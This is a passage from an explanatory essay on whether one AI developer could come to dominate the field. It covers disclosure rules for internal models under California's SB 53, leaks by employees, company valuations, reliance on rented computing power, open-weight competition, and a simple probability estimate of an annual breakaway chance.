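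Neither law makes a developer tell the public that it has trained a stronger model. Under SB 53, a developer must report on a new model when it makes the model available to others. If it keeps the model internal, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risks from internal use. The law exempts those summaries from public records requests. State officials may therefore know a good deal about the models that alarmed Madison Mills's sources, while voters know only what staff tell reporters. This is better than having no official informed, but it resembles the situation in 1944, when only a few leaders in Congress knew about the atomic bomb.

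The public may learn more through financial law. Nvidia reported the government's April 2025 letter to its shareholders, which is how the public learned of it. Anthropic listed its shares in the autumn of 2026, so it now has similar duties to report important events to investors. According to Basu, Anthropic had already warned investors in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its listing and will have fewer such duties until it goes ahead.

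The table includes only secrets that someone revealed, so it can't show what share of all secrets came out. A third developer could have a stronger model and not appear in the table if its staff were contented and it had no dispute with the government. The entries do suggest that employees are the main check on what companies say about themselves. That check could weaken if AI systems take over more of the research and fewer people know enough to talk.

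### One company or several

Some evidence supports Hadshar's fear that one group will get far ahead. The Center for American Progress names only three developers with a clear lead: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Madison Mills's sources say internal models are advancing rapidly in areas that include AI research. If a company keeps its best model private, only its own researchers get whatever help that model gives, and rivals limited to the public version would fall further behind.

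But the cryptography findings suggest that the leading developers are close together. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, apparently within months of each other, and Google reported some progress. A developer years ahead of its rivals, as GCHQ and IBM once were in cryptography, would probably have been the only one to make these discoveries. The companies won't say exactly when they made them, so one could still be a few months ahead, which could matter a great deal if AI speeds up AI research enough.

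Investors have also changed their view of which AI company is ahead. In the autumn of 2025 they valued OpenAI at $500 billion and Anthropic at $183 billion. A year later, according to the reports that Basu cites, Anthropic had set out how it could reach a valuation of more than $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking money at about $1.4 trillion. If both figures hold, the lead reversed within a year, which is poor evidence that one company has locked in its dominance. The two companies' combined valuation would also have risen from less than $0.7 trillion to nearly $3.5 trillion, so wealth was gathering in a very small group even as the order within it changed. Rockefeller's example is a reason not to equate that wealth with control.

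Revenue and spending also point to a small group rather than a single winner. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's reached about $9 billion by the end of that year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent a combined total of roughly $400 billion in 2025 on data centres and other long-lived assets. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies like these, some of which also own large stakes in them. This dependence makes their position different from that of Standard Oil, which owned its refineries.

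Nvidia may come closest to the position of the Medici family, with many other companies tied to it. It sells chips to nearly all the leading developers and has invested in several of them. But its hold over them is weaker than the comparison suggests, because Google trains its models on chips it designs itself, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them, are another obstacle to a monopoly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, about four months after OpenAI first showed a version of o1 to the public. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the best closed model's lead over the best open one on a popular ranking based on users' votes fell from 8.0% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February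 2025. Both figures predate the internal models of 2026 and measure what users like in a chatbot rather than what a model can do for a security agency.

A few people could end up deciding things for everyone else even if the companies never merge. Six of them signed the September accord, eight technology companies backed the NSA's warning in December, and two fierce competitors then issued a joint statement after consulting the government on what to disclose. Such cooperation is sensible when a weakness threatens everyone's bank accounts. But it also means that counting competitors can overstate how widely the important decisions are spread, because rivals may still agree with one another, and with officials, on what the public should hear.

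Two years are too short to settle whether one developer will eventually dominate. Suppose that such a breakaway had the same chance p of happening in any year, and that it hasn't happened yet. The calculation that set an upper limit on the risk of coups in rich democracies then gives

(1 − p)² = 0.05, so p = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78

Two years without the event are therefore compatible with an annual chance as high as 78%. It is also harder to be sure that it hasn't happened than it was for coups, because everybody notices when soldiers seize a capital. Public rankings compare only the models that companies choose to release. If the leading developers start keeping their best models to themselves, as some people inside Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed, those rankings could still show a close race after one company had won it.
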